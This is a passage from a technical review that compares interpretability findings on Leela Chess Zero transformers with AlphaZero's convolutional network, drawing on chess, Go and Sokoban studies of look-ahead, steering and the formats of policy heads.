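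T82's MLPs process each square separately, so the last one can only use information that attention has already moved to that square. AlphaZero has no per-square step, because every convolution mixes neighbouring squares. The claim that the reversal happens in the final MLP therefore can't carry over to AlphaZero.

The more general claim, that late layers sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one, doesn't depend on the type of layer. A researcher could test it on T30 by applying the simple lens to puzzles that T30 gets wrong and counting how often the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer. The researcher would also need to count how often other plausible moves ranked first, because with 20 layers of readouts, some correct moves will rank first by chance.

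Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four more Lc0 networks, with widths from 256 to 768 and either 10 or 15 layers, so the effect isn't specific to T82. But these networks are all transformers that normalise the running sum in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cause is chess, this normalisation or neural networks generally. Testing T30 would narrow this down, because it has neither attention nor LayerNorm.

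### The preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers suppress the right move because training taught the network to prefer safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. To measure such preferences, they scored every legal move with concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety:

preference for c at layer l = Σ over moves m of π_l(m) · (c after m − c before m)

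π_l(m) is the lens's probability for move m after layer l. If that probability is 70% for a move that improves the king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% for a move that worsens it by 10, the layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 hundredths of a pawn.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is a correlation with depth, so the researchers also changed the preference and checked whether the puzzle results changed.

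They calculated the direction v in the activations that most increases T82's preference for a concept, and added it to every square at one layer:

h_new = h + α · (average length of h) · v

The best setting on the general set of 10,000 puzzles steers against reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. This is a strong intervention, since the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. It raises the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. T82 solves 519 puzzles it had missed and misses 129 it had solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which wasn't used to choose the setting, T82 finds the solution in 71.7% with steering. Steering in random directions helps much less.

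The 71.7% result is good evidence that a more aggressive T82 would solve most of these puzzles, but weaker evidence that a preference for safety overrode the solutions. The same steering also solves 34.4% of the puzzles in which the correct move never ranked first at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward forcing moves should solve more of them.

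Sandmann and colleagues examined this objection. Concepts that better separate forcing moves from other moves do tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But steering with the opponent's threats exceeds what this relationship predicts by more than steering with any other concept. Steering at layer 2 also recovers many puzzles, and about three quarters of that gain appears only in the final layer, as expected if steering weakens an override. Safety seems to be part of the cause, but the researchers have not identified how the network implements the preference, and puzzles can't measure how much the steering would weaken play in ordinary games.

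They also tested whether training had rewarded T82's behavior by running the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used to produce T82's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so training would have pushed T82 toward the solution if the position had come up, which it probably never did. This test does not show whether the training games account for the caution.

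The full engine usually finds the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, playing it in 53.7% of them with a search of 8 positions and in 97.8% with 800. If AlphaZero's network has the same weakness, its published games would hardly reveal it, because its search would usually correct the move, so someone would have to examine the raw network. The concept measure needs only move probabilities, and the steering needs only activations and gradients, so both would work on a convolutional network.

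### Splitting BT4 into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore trained substitutes for BT4's layers that do the same work with features that are easier to interpret. For the MLPs they used transcoders. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x on one square and learns to reproduce its output y:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

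y ≈ W_D z + b_D

The first step calculates the strength of 16,384 features and sets all but the 30 strongest to zero. The second step adds up the output directions of those 30. Poupart's sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder approximates part of the network's computation.

For attention they used Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It replaces a layer's 32 heads with 16,384 much simpler ones, again with 30 active per square. Each carries a single number between squares:

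z_i = Σ over squares j of A_ij · (w · x_j)

Here w · x_j is the number computed from square j, and A_ij is that number's weight in the sum for square i. The individual terms show which squares the information came from.

The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer's output but not all of it, so their features miss part of BT4's computation. They do worst on attention in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues reduce the impact of these errors by testing each feature's effect in BT4's own activations.

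To check their interpretations, they wrote a rule for each named feature and measured the feature's precision and recall against it. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of the squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Layer and part | Interpretation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, MLP | An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
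| 0, attention | Squares that an opponent's rook covers along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1, MLP | Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 8, attention | Squares that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 13, MLP | Squares where one's own queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14, MLP | Start square of the most likely move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 14, MLP | Target square of the most likely move | 99.2% | 78.7% |

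The feature names fit simple facts about pieces better than they fit tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to several features sharing one concept. With a recall of 1.7%, the "start square" feature activates on only 1.7% of start squares, so it must respond to something more specific than its name suggests. The 21 features listed are also a selection from about 490,000. In a broader check, three chess players rated how consistently features respond, using a scale from 1 to 5. They gave transcoder features 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05.

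The layers in this table don't reliably indicate where the same concepts appear in AlphaZero. BT4 has an imprecise feature for mate threats in layer 1, while the score of AlphaZero's mate-threat probe rises throughout the network. BT4 has information from the whole board before its first layer, so a concept can appear much earlier than in AlphaZero.

Lorsa features have no counterpart in AlphaZero. A transcoder could work if it reproduced the output of a whole residual block. Each block contains two 3×3 convolutions, so its output on one square depends on a 5×5 patch. The transcoder would therefore need 25 × 256 = 6,400 inputs, compared with 1,024 for BT4. Outsiders could train one on T30 and check whether it finds features for the same concepts.

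### Three moves competing in one position

Lin and colleagues use these features to explain why BT4 fails to favor a mate in one. White can mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4's policy gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since BT4's policy alone solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

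Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop covers h7. Blocking what they bring from d3 lowers the probability of mate only to 23.4%, probably because several features carry the same information. A much stronger push against these features lowers it to 0.7%.

Another feature marks squares that a black rook on f7 defends along its rank. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied this activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of mate fell to 9.3%. This is convincing evidence that BT4 uses the feature to evaluate whether the capture is safe.

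Their explanation of the failure is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raises it to 90.6%. They conclude that the pawn makes White's position look so secure that BT4 undervalues a direct win.

Removing the pawn's feature is nearly the same as removing the pawn, so the second result adds little to the first. The steps that should link the pawn to the choice of move have small effects. Weakening a later feature for queen exchanges raises the mating move's probability by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowers the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. These changes are far too small to explain the jump of more than 60 points, so most of the cause remains unknown.

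### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and record how much a given move's probability changes. The features with the largest effects form the move's pathway. To measure how much the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves overlap, they divide the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features across the two pathways.

With 100 features per move, the average overlap is 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square. Features also affect later features on their own move's pathway much more than those on the other move's. Lin and colleagues take these results as evidence that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel.

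The 8.39% overlap in positions where BT4's top two moves are close supports largely separate pathways. The overlap is only 1.63% in positions where BT4 strongly favours one move, but this figure is less informative because the second move in those positions has a probability of 10% or less, and Lin and colleagues say that results are noisier for moves below 25%.

Across 1,000 random positions, the features that affect the top move also become concentrated on its start and target squares, which account for nearly all of the effect by the last layer. Lin and colleagues connect this to BT4's policy head, which scores each move from exactly those squares. This probably also explains part of the separation between pathways, since two moves usually end on different squares.

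A researcher could test both findings on T30 without using attention features, by patching one square at a time and recording which moves it affects. But AlphaZero's policy head has a different format, so there is less reason to expect its information to gather on the target square.

### Findings shared by T82 and BT4

T82 and BT4 have the same number of layers and the same general design, but differ in width, input and training. Although no study has applied the same method to both networks, the findings on each can still be compared on a few points.

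Look-ahead has the strongest evidence of appearing in both T82 and BT4. Lin and colleagues traced BT4's pathway in a mate-in-two position that appears to be the knight puzzle from the T82 experiments. Features for rook attacks are active on h4, where the rook will later give mate, and an attention feature in layer 14 carries information back to g6, the square of the sacrifice. This agrees with the patching results for T82, although it is a single example and the layer differs. The move's own squares also seem to matter more in the late layers of both networks. In T82, patching shows that the first move's target square becomes the most important after layer 12.

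The evidence for a shared preference for safe play is much weaker. BT4's failure to give mate on h7 looks like one of T82's forgotten puzzles, but Lin and colleagues did not read out BT4's choice after each layer, so nobody knows whether the mating move was its top choice after an earlier layer. BT4's top choice in that position is a capture with check, whereas T82 mostly replaces the solution with a quiet move. The largest network in which Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles is narrower than BT4. BT4 normalises its running sum as T82 does, so their lens should work on it without further changes.

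## Experiments that compare convolution with attention

T82 and BT4 both use attention, so a mechanism found in both could still depend on attention, which AlphaZero lacks. A mechanism that links distant squares might not carry over, because each of AlphaZero's convolutions passes information only between neighbouring squares. A short calculation shows how much this limits AlphaZero, and experiments on chess and Go networks show how the difference matters in practice.

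### How far information can travel in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's input convolution moves information one square in any direction, and each residual block moves it two more. After b blocks, information has therefore travelled at most

reach = 1 + 2b

squares, with a diagonal step counting as one. The trip from a1 to h8, the longest on the board, takes three blocks. If h8 then has to influence a1, the information travels 14 squares in total and needs seven blocks. AlphaZero has 19 blocks, or 20 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Either number leaves room for five trips across the whole board, one after another.

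The knight puzzle requires less of a network, which might find the sacrifice on g6 by linking the rook on d4 to h4, then h4 to the black king on h8, and then the king's square to g6.

| Chain of transfers | Squares travelled | Residual blocks needed | Attention layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to h8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| a1 to h8 and back | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| d4 to h4 to h8 to g6 (knight puzzle) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
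| Five trips across the board | 35 | 17 | 5 |

These are minimum depths, because the network also has to compute something at each stop. Every square along the way also has to hold the information in some of its 256 numbers. Even so, AlphaZero could complete the knight puzzle's chain in about a quarter of its body. Distance makes look-ahead use more of AlphaZero's capacity but doesn't rule it out, at least for lines of three moves.

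The bigger difference is that a convolution reads the same neighbouring squares with the same weights in every position, while an attention head can read from h4 in one position and from a7 in the next, depending on what the squares contain. The flow of information in AlphaZero can still depend on the position, because a ReLU can stop a signal at any square. For example, a signal from a bishop could travel up a diagonal and stop at the first piece it meets.

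Convolution may have a small advantage here, because a blocked line stops the signal automatically. An attention head that links a1 to h8 needs separate information about whether the diagonal is open. The Leela Chess Zero developers describe a head in layer 10 of BT4 that usually picks out the enemy pieces able to move to a given square. In one position, it also wrongly picks out a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away. The developers suspect that the head looks for the right types of piece at a knight's, bishop's or rook's distance, without checking that each piece can move that way. Convolutions that detect knight moves look for a knight at a fixed offset, so they should be less likely to make this mistake.

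### How much stronger Lc0's transformers are

Lc0's developers adopted transformers because their convolutional networks often missed ideas that involve squares far apart. As Monroe and Chalmers point out, the AlphaZero paper had already warned that convolution might suit chess poorly, because long-range interactions matter more in chess than in Go.

Leela Chess Zero puts BT4's raw policy 270 Elo points above T78's, which corresponds to an expected score of about 83% in games between them. But the project's timeline suggests that attention alone did not produce this gain. BT1, the project's first transformer, was only 13 points stronger than T78, although it needed less than half the computation. BT2 added smolgen, more attention heads and more layers, and its lead over T78 was 123 points. BT3 raised the lead to 179 with more heads and a new input stage, and BT4 reached 270 with a network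 roughly twice as large. These networks date from different years, so their training may have differed too.

Monroe and colleagues made a more careful comparison between the transformer Leela-CF and Leela-CNN, which is very probably T78. Leela-CF's policy scored 278 points higher. They also ran the full engine with each network and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. With search, the transformer's lead shrank to between 105 and 112 points, so the gap between the raw networks is larger than the gap in match results.

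In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested AlphaZero's own network, which they had access to because they work at Google DeepMind. They give its size as 27.6 million parameters. They also tested T82, but described it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks because its design was undocumented at the time. Readers who trust that description would mistake the result for a comparison of two convolutional networks.

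Both papers tie their ratings to the same DeepMind transformer, at 2299, and use the same set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. That makes it possible to line up all four networks:

| Network | Body | Rating of the policy | Puzzles solved by the policy | Puzzles solved by comparing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Convolutional | 1777 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Leela-CNN | Convolutional, with squeeze-and-excitation | 2096 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
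| T82 | Transformer | 2292 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Leela-CF | Transformer | 2374 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

In the last column, the network evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value. Small differences in the table mean little, because the two papers' puzzle scores for the same DeepMind transformers differ by up to three percentage points.

Leela-CNN, which has no attention, closes about half of the rating gap between AlphaZero and Leela-CF and more than two thirds of the puzzle gap. Compared with AlphaZero, it has squeeze-and-excitation units, more recent training and about seven times as many parameters. It solves 82% of the puzzles in a single pass per move, where a puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution. A large convolutional network can evidently learn what it needs to solve most tactical puzzles.

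AlphaZero's policy is much weaker at this, but it still solves more than half of the puzzles. AlphaZero also has the largest gap between the last two columns, at 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for Leela-CNN and 7 for T82. So its value head often identifies a good move from the resulting position when the policy failed to choose that move. This suggests that AlphaZero's policy looks ahead less well than the later networks' policies. Since Leela-CNN's gap is close to T82's, size and training probably explain more of this weakness than convolution does.

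### Why a transformer needs to know how pieces move

Attention has no built-in sense of where squares are. Unless a network receives some description of position, an attention head treats the 64 squares as an unordered set. Monroe and Chalmers trained the same 6-million-parameter transformer with three descriptions:

- An absolute encoding adds a learned vector to each square's activations.
- A relative bias adds a learned number to the attention score, which depends on how many ranks and files separate the two squares.
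- A scheme from language research, by Shaw and others, adds learned vectors to the query, the key and the information that passes between the squares.

The third scheme calculates the attention score as

score(i, j) = (q_i + a_ij) · (k_j + b_ij) / √d

where a_ij and b_ij are the learned vectors for the pair of squares i and j, and d is the length of the queries and keys. Multiplied out, this contains terms such as q_i · b_ij, in which the importance of a geometric relation depends on what square i holds. A square with a bishop can therefore favour its diagonals, while a square with a rook favours its rank and file.

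The network predicted the search's preferred move 57.4% of the time with the absolute encoding, 58.2% with the relative bias and 59.3% with the third scheme. Doubling the size of a network like this adds about 1.5 percentage points, so switching from the absolute encoding to the third scheme helps slightly more than doubling the size. Monroe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smolgen's method in place of the third scheme, and again the absolute encoding did worst and the relative bias came second. Smolgen's method raised puzzle accuracy from 61.0% with the absolute encoding to 64.2%, and playing strength by 83 points.

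These are the best-controlled experiments on Lc0's architecture, because they hold the training data and almost everything else constant. They show that a large part of the benefit comes from adapting attention to the way pieces move, but they don't include a convolutional network. Adding one would take little compute, since each network in the second experiment took about four days to train on a single processor. Training a small convolutional network and a small attention network on the same games would also let researchers compare their mechanisms without differences in size affecting the results.

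Monroe and Chalmers compared their small transformer with AlphaZero. The transformer's policy was rated 2105 and solved 65.3% of the puzzles, while AlphaZero's policy was rated 1620 and solved 61.0%. The transformer used about an eighth of the computation. These AlphaZero figures come from an earlier version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper than the figures in the table above, and the two sets differ by 157 rating points and 5 percentage points for what should be the same network. The small transformer also learned from games that a network of about 100 million parameters had played with search, and it trained on several additional targets. Its lead over AlphaZero therefore can't be used to measure the benefit of attention.

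### Why another team found little benefit

Czech, Blüml and colleagues found in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) that switching to transformers helped less than giving the network better inputs. They trimmed a generic vision transformer until it took as long per position as their other networks, about 50 microseconds, and it was the weakest player in their tournament. A hybrid with a few transformer blocks among many convolutional ones beat a reimplementation of AlphaZero by about 30 points.

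Even this small gain may not come from attention. At roughly equal speed, a version with no transformer blocks predicted 58.67% of the moves in human games, the same as the hybrid with two. With four transformer blocks, accuracy fell to 57.57%. The hybrid also used a more efficient kind of convolution than AlphaZero.

The new inputs added about 97 points. They include the material balance, the pieces giving check, and whether the players have only bishops of opposite colours. All of this can be computed from the positions of the pieces, but a convolutional network normally has to collect such information from across the board. Several of the new planes supply it on every square from the start. The gain fits the view that convolution is inefficient at gathering distant information. Together with a change to the value output, the new inputs made the AlphaZero reimplementation about 180 points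 stronger.

The results don't contradict each other, because the two projects tested different kinds of transformer. Czech and colleagues used a generic design, and the position-encoding experiments show how much weaker a transformer is when its design doesn't reflect the geometry of chess. Czech and colleagues also trained on about a million human games, while Monroe and Chalmers used 53 million self-play games for their small network and 500 million for their large one. Transformers often need more data than convolutional networks because less structure is built into them. In addition, Czech and colleagues required very fast networks and tested them with search, which reduces the advantage of a better policy. They expected transformers designed for chess to do better, and called Lc0's experiments promising.

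For interpretability, the useful conclusion is that attention by itself does not guarantee better chess, so strength can't tell researchers which mechanisms a network uses. Comparing activations would be more informative. A researcher could record the activations of T78 and BT4 on the same positions and measure whether both networks treat the same pairs of positions as similar. One standard measure, linear centred kernel alignment, is

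similarity = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two networks' activation matrices, with one row per position and each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the two networks can have different widths. Outsiders can make this comparison because Lc0's networks are published, but a high score would not show how each network computes what it represents.

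### How a convolutional Go network reads ladders

The most detailed evidence about mechanisms in a network like AlphaZero's comes from Go. Silver and colleagues used the same architecture for chess, shogi and Go except where they stated otherwise. Leela Zero is an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, the Go system from which AlphaZero developed. Its largest network has 256 filters per residual block, as AlphaZero's does, but it has more blocks (40).

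*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how this network judges ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group of stones, the defender extends the group by one stone, and the attacker renews the threat. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. If the defender already has a stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes. A human player checks for a ladder breaker by following the forced moves across the board.

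Du made 50 pairs of positions that differ only in whether a breaker is present. Without one, the network gives the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7%, and with one, 3.4% (both are averages of log probabilities, converted back). Du then patched activations from the position with the breaker into the run without it, and measured

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

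An effect of 100% means the patch alone makes the network behave as if the breaker were there. Patching channel 118 alone in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

The result shows that convolution can bring information from a distant point to the move it affects, and that one narrow component can carry most of that information. In Du's example, information from the breaker takes at least four layers to reach the square of the ladder move, and channel 118 clearly distinguishes the two positions by layer 4, which is almost as early as the reach of the convolutions allows.

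But this isn't look-ahead in the sense of the T82 experiments. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder no longer existed, channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to respond to a stone on a certain diagonal path whether or not there is a ladder to break, so other parts of the network must detect the ladder. In addition, the breaker is already on the board, while T82's activations on h4 concern a move that nobody has played.

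The network's errors also suggest that it learned a pattern rather than simulating the moves. Du limited the dataset to two starting lengths because the network did much worse on shorter and longer ladders. A network that simulated the moves should do better when more of the ladder is already on the board. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in the training games, since strong players seldom play them out.

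How the network computes channel 118 is less clear. Du identified 154 contributions from individual channels in layers 0 to 3, but together they reproduce only about 40% of the channel's effect. A researcher looking for look-ahead in AlphaZero might also find one channel easily but have difficulty explaining how the network computes it, because the computation is spread over dozens of other channels.

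Du also found that in Leela Zero, information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point through all the layers. This makes it more plausible that AlphaZero would keep information about a future move to h4 on h4, so that patching one square could work. However, some of Leela Zero's channels store everything one row lower, which frees the top edge for information about passing, a legal move in Go. The Leela Chess Zero project noticed something similar in BT4, where about half the heads in layer 12 read from b2, b4 and a3, perhaps because those squares store information about the whole board. Both kinds of network may therefore use some squares for purposes unrelated to the pieces on them.

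Du also measured each layer's direct effect on the ladder move. When no breaker is present, some late layers counteract the rest of the network and make it less confident in the ladder. Sandmann and colleagues found a much stronger version of this effect in T82, whose last layer overturns correct moves. Leela Zero has neither attention nor LayerNorm, so neither is needed for late layers to reduce confidence in a good move. Du suggests that these layers may prevent overconfidence, and reports no case in which they reversed the network's choice.

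### A weakness that seems to come from convolution

Attention also appears to change a mechanism in Go networks. A group of stones is safe from capture if it has two eyes, which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. Strong Go networks sometimes evaluate large ring-shaped groups as safe when they are about to be captured.

A commenter on Du's post, who had examined Go networks before, reports the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs based on AlphaZero's method. The commenter proposed that the network passes a partial count of eyes from stone to stone, and that in a ring the count goes round and the network adds the same eye more than once. No one had confirmed this mechanism at the time, but one would expect this sort of error from a network that can only pass information between neighbours.

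If that explanation is right, attention should help, because it can collect information from the whole ring at once. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates transformer blocks with residual blocks in a Go network. The mean squared error in recognising circular patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07, and the attack probability of a program that exploits the weakness fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. Accuracy in recognising ladders rose from 59.2% to 80.0%. Overall strength changed less, with the win rate in 19×19 Go rising from 53.6% to 60.9%.

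Unlike the chess comparisons, this experiment compares the two architectures on specific skills. It suggests that convolutional and attention-based networks of similar strength can differ a lot on patterns that span the board. The effect should be smaller in chess, because information can cross a chessboard in three residual blocks, compared with nine for a Go board, and because chess has no groups of unlimited size whose safety the network must work out stone by stone.

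The four programs made the same unusual error even though they had different code and training games. This is informal evidence, from one person's experiments, that networks trained by AlphaZero's method, such as AlphaZero and T30, share more than the basic concepts any strong player needs.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Stronger evidence that convolutional networks can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC, which uses convolutional layers and has no separate search program.

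The researchers first used probes to find concepts that a plan would need, then traced how the agent forms plans internally. Finally, they changed the plans inside the network and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans appear during training at the same time as the agent begins to benefit from extra computation before a move. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once and develops several possibilities in parallel.

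This shows that a convolutional network can learn to form a plan and act on it, so attention isn't necessary for planning. But DRC is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps a memory between steps, so it can extend a plan a little with each repetition. AlphaZero's network runs once per position, through blocks that each have their own weights, and keeps nothing for the next move. A repeated search procedure would have to fit into its 19 or 20 blocks, with a separate copy in each block that uses it.

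Sokoban also has no opponent, whereas a chess network has to consider replies that make its own plan fail. AlphaZero's tree search does this during a game. DRC had no tree search, so its training favored internal planning more strongly. The plans found in DRC make look-ahead in AlphaZero more plausible, but they provide little evidence of how much look-ahead AlphaZero learned.

### What AlphaZero's own activations contain

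McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's activations directly with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method looks for groups of channels that tend to be active together. It takes a table A with one row per square of each position and one column per channel, and approximates it as

A ≈ W F, with no negative numbers in W or F

Each row of F describes one group of channels, called a factor, and W shows how strongly each factor is active on every square. AlphaZero's activations suit this method because the ReLU has removed the negative numbers. Researchers can draw a factor as a map of the board for any position and use the map to guess what the factor responds to.

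In the first layer, the factor for diagonal moves covers up to three squares. This fits the reach calculation, since information can travel exactly three squares through the input convolution and one block. It also suggests that McGrath and colleagues' first layer includes a residual block, which would favour a count of 20. Most attention heads in Monroe and Chalmers' largest transformer also follow the movement of one type of piece, but in that network a head in the first layer can already span the board.

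McGrath and colleagues also found factors that relate to the choice of move. They call this work preliminary, and they did not alter the factors to test whether doing so changes the choice. A factor could be active on the squares of likely next moves without representing anything about later moves. The factorisations are public, so anyone could check whether a factor is active on the target square of a third move, if the published positions include suitable tactics. A clear match would be the first direct sign in AlphaZero of the information that Jenner and colleagues found in T82.

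### Which Lc0 mechanisms AlphaZero probably shares

The evidence supports some of Lc0's reported mechanisms in AlphaZero much better than others:

| Finding in Lc0's transformers | In AlphaZero | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents the lines along which pieces move | Very likely | AlphaZero's own factors trace diagonal moves |
| Information from a distant square reaches the square of the current move and affects the choice | Likely | Leela Zero does this for ladder breakers, and AlphaZero has enough blocks |
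| The network stores information about a specific future move on that move's target square | Undecided, but plausible | Leela Zero mostly keeps information in place; nobody has tested for a future move |
| One component carries much of this information | Undecided | Channel 118 plays such a role in Leela Zero, but for a stone already on the board |
| Information about a future move jumps directly to the current move's square, as in L12H12 | Impossible beyond neighbouring squares | A convolution reads only adjacent squares |
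| Links between squares change with the stage of the game, as with smolgen | Unlikely in that form | AlphaZero's filters have fixed weights |
| Late layers replace a correct move with a wrong one | Undecided | Some late layers in Leela Zero oppose the ladder move but don't reverse the choice |
| Candidate moves have largely separate pathways | Undecided | No comparable test exists for a convolutional network |

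The evidence for look-ahead would be much stronger if it came from one network. The Go study shows a causal mechanism in a close relative of AlphaZero but no future move, while the Sokoban study shows real plans in a more distant kind of network. T78 would be a good place to look for both, because it solves enough tactical puzzles to provide plenty of test positions for the patching experiments that Jenner and colleagues ran on T82. A positive result would still need confirmation in T30, which is much closer to AlphaZero's design.

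## What the policy and value outputs change

AlphaZero and Lc0's recent networks also differ in their output layers. The policy and value heads contain few of a network's weights, but all the gradients that train the body pass through them. A head's format can therefore influence what the body computes and which squares it stores the results on.

### How each network scores a move

AlphaZero's policy head produces 73 numbers on each square, one for every type of move that a piece standing there could make. Silver and colleagues list 56 queen-like moves (one to seven squares in each of eight directions), 8 knight moves and 9 underpromotions, in which a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen. The score for a rook move from d4 to h4 is therefore on d4, among the moves of four squares to the right. The last step of such a head is

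score(i, m) = w_m · n_i + b_m

Here i is the start square, m is the type of move, and n_i stands for the numbers on and around square i. The learned weights w_m and the constant b_m are the same for every square.

T82's head uses the start square and the target square in the same way. Jenner and colleagues describe two small networks that process each square separately. One computes a source vector s_i and the other a target vector t_j, each with 768 numbers. A move's score is their product:

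score(i → j) = s_i · t_j

This gives a 64×64 table with an entry for every pair of squares. A few extra parts handle promotions.

Leela Chess Zero documents two formats from its convolutional networks. One resembles AlphaZero's head. It applies two 3×3 convolutions and produces 80 planes, of which it uses 73. The other, which the documentation calls "classical", applies one convolution and then connects every square to every move:

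score(k) = Σ over squares q of w_kq · x_q + b_k

Here k is one of 1,858 moves, x_q stands for the numbers on square q, and each move-square pair has its own weights w_kq. In this fully connected format, the score for the rook move to h4 can depend on the numbers on a1 as easily as on those on d4.

The number 1,858 follows from Poupart's description of the list. There are 1,456 queen moves and 336 knight moves, counted from every square of an empty board, and promotions add 66. AlphaZero's 64 × 73 = 4,672 scores cover the same moves, and the remaining 2,814 are for moves that would leave the board or promote a pawn on the wrong rank.

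The documentation doesn't specify which format T30 uses. The fully connected one seems more likely, because T30 is one of the project's older families and the documentation lists the convolutional format as current. Inspecting T30's published weights would settle this.

| Policy head | Network | Squares in the last layer that affect the score for a rook move from d4 to h4 |
|---|---|---|
| 73 move types per square | AlphaZero | d4 and squares near it |
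| Convolutional, 73 of 80 planes | Some of Lc0's convolutional networks | The 5×5 patch around d4 |
| Fully connected | Probably T30 | All 64 |
| Source vector × target vector | T82 | d4 and h4 |

The policy format seems to matter little for playing strength. Silver and colleagues also trained AlphaZero for chess with a flat list of moves, and it learned slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final result. They did not examine whether the change affected which squares the body stored its information on.

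### Where information about the current move has to go

T82's policy head computes a move's score from the move's start and target squares, so the information that decides the score has to be on one or both of those squares by the last layer. This probably explains much of why patching the first move's target square has the largest effect in the late layers, and why features in BT4 concentrate on the start and target squares. In AlphaZero, the information has to end up at or near the start square.

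If AlphaZero's head consists of two 3×3 convolutions, as Lc0's convolutional format does, the score for the rook move from d4 to h4 depends only on the last block's output in the 5×5 area from b2 to f6. Changing the activations on h4 after the last block therefore can't affect the score. Changing them one block earlier can, because the last block carries information two squares, from h4 to f4. For a bishop move from a1 to h8, a change on h8 has to come at least three blocks before the end to affect the score. In T82, by contrast, the target square affects the score directly, even after the last block.

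If DeepMind repeated the patching experiments on AlphaZero, the start square of the first move should therefore become the most important one in the last layers. The knight puzzle would be a poor test of this, because a knight's target always lies inside the 5×5 patch around its start. Queen, rook and bishop moves of three or more squares would test it better.

T30 may not show the same shift. If its head is fully connected, a move's score can depend on any square, so the body doesn't need to bring the information back to the move's starting square. T30 would then be a less accurate stand-in for AlphaZero in the last few layers than its body suggests. A convolutional Lc0 network with the 73-plane format would be better for this question.

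### Why T82 might store future moves on their target squares

The policy head scores the current move using only its source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves on their source and target squares. This was only half right, since target squares turned out to matter much more than source squares for both the first move and the third.

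The formula for T82's head can't explain this preference, because it would allow the network to store all the scores on either the start squares or the target squares. To store them on the start squares, the network could make each target vector t_j a fixed code that identifies square j, and s_i could hold the score for every target. Each vector has 768 numbers, which is more than enough for 64 squares. To store them on the targets, the network could use fixed codes for the start squares instead.

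A more likely reason is that what a move achieves depends largely on where the piece lands. A rook that moves to h4 attacks from there, so h4 is a convenient place for the network to work out what the rook attacks. The choice of altered positions may add to the effect. In the knight puzzle, the change on h6 leaves the rook's path from d4 to h4 open and affects only what the rook can do once it arrives. If this explanation is right, AlphaZero should also store future moves on their target squares, despite its different head.

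Measuring the effect of patching on T82's value output tests this explanation more fairly than measuring it on the policy output. The value head reduces each square to 32 numbers, joins them into a list of 2,048 and passes this list through a small network, so its design doesn't favour the target squares of moves. This test still can't rule out the policy head's influence, because both heads share one body, and training through the policy head could have affected where the body stores information.

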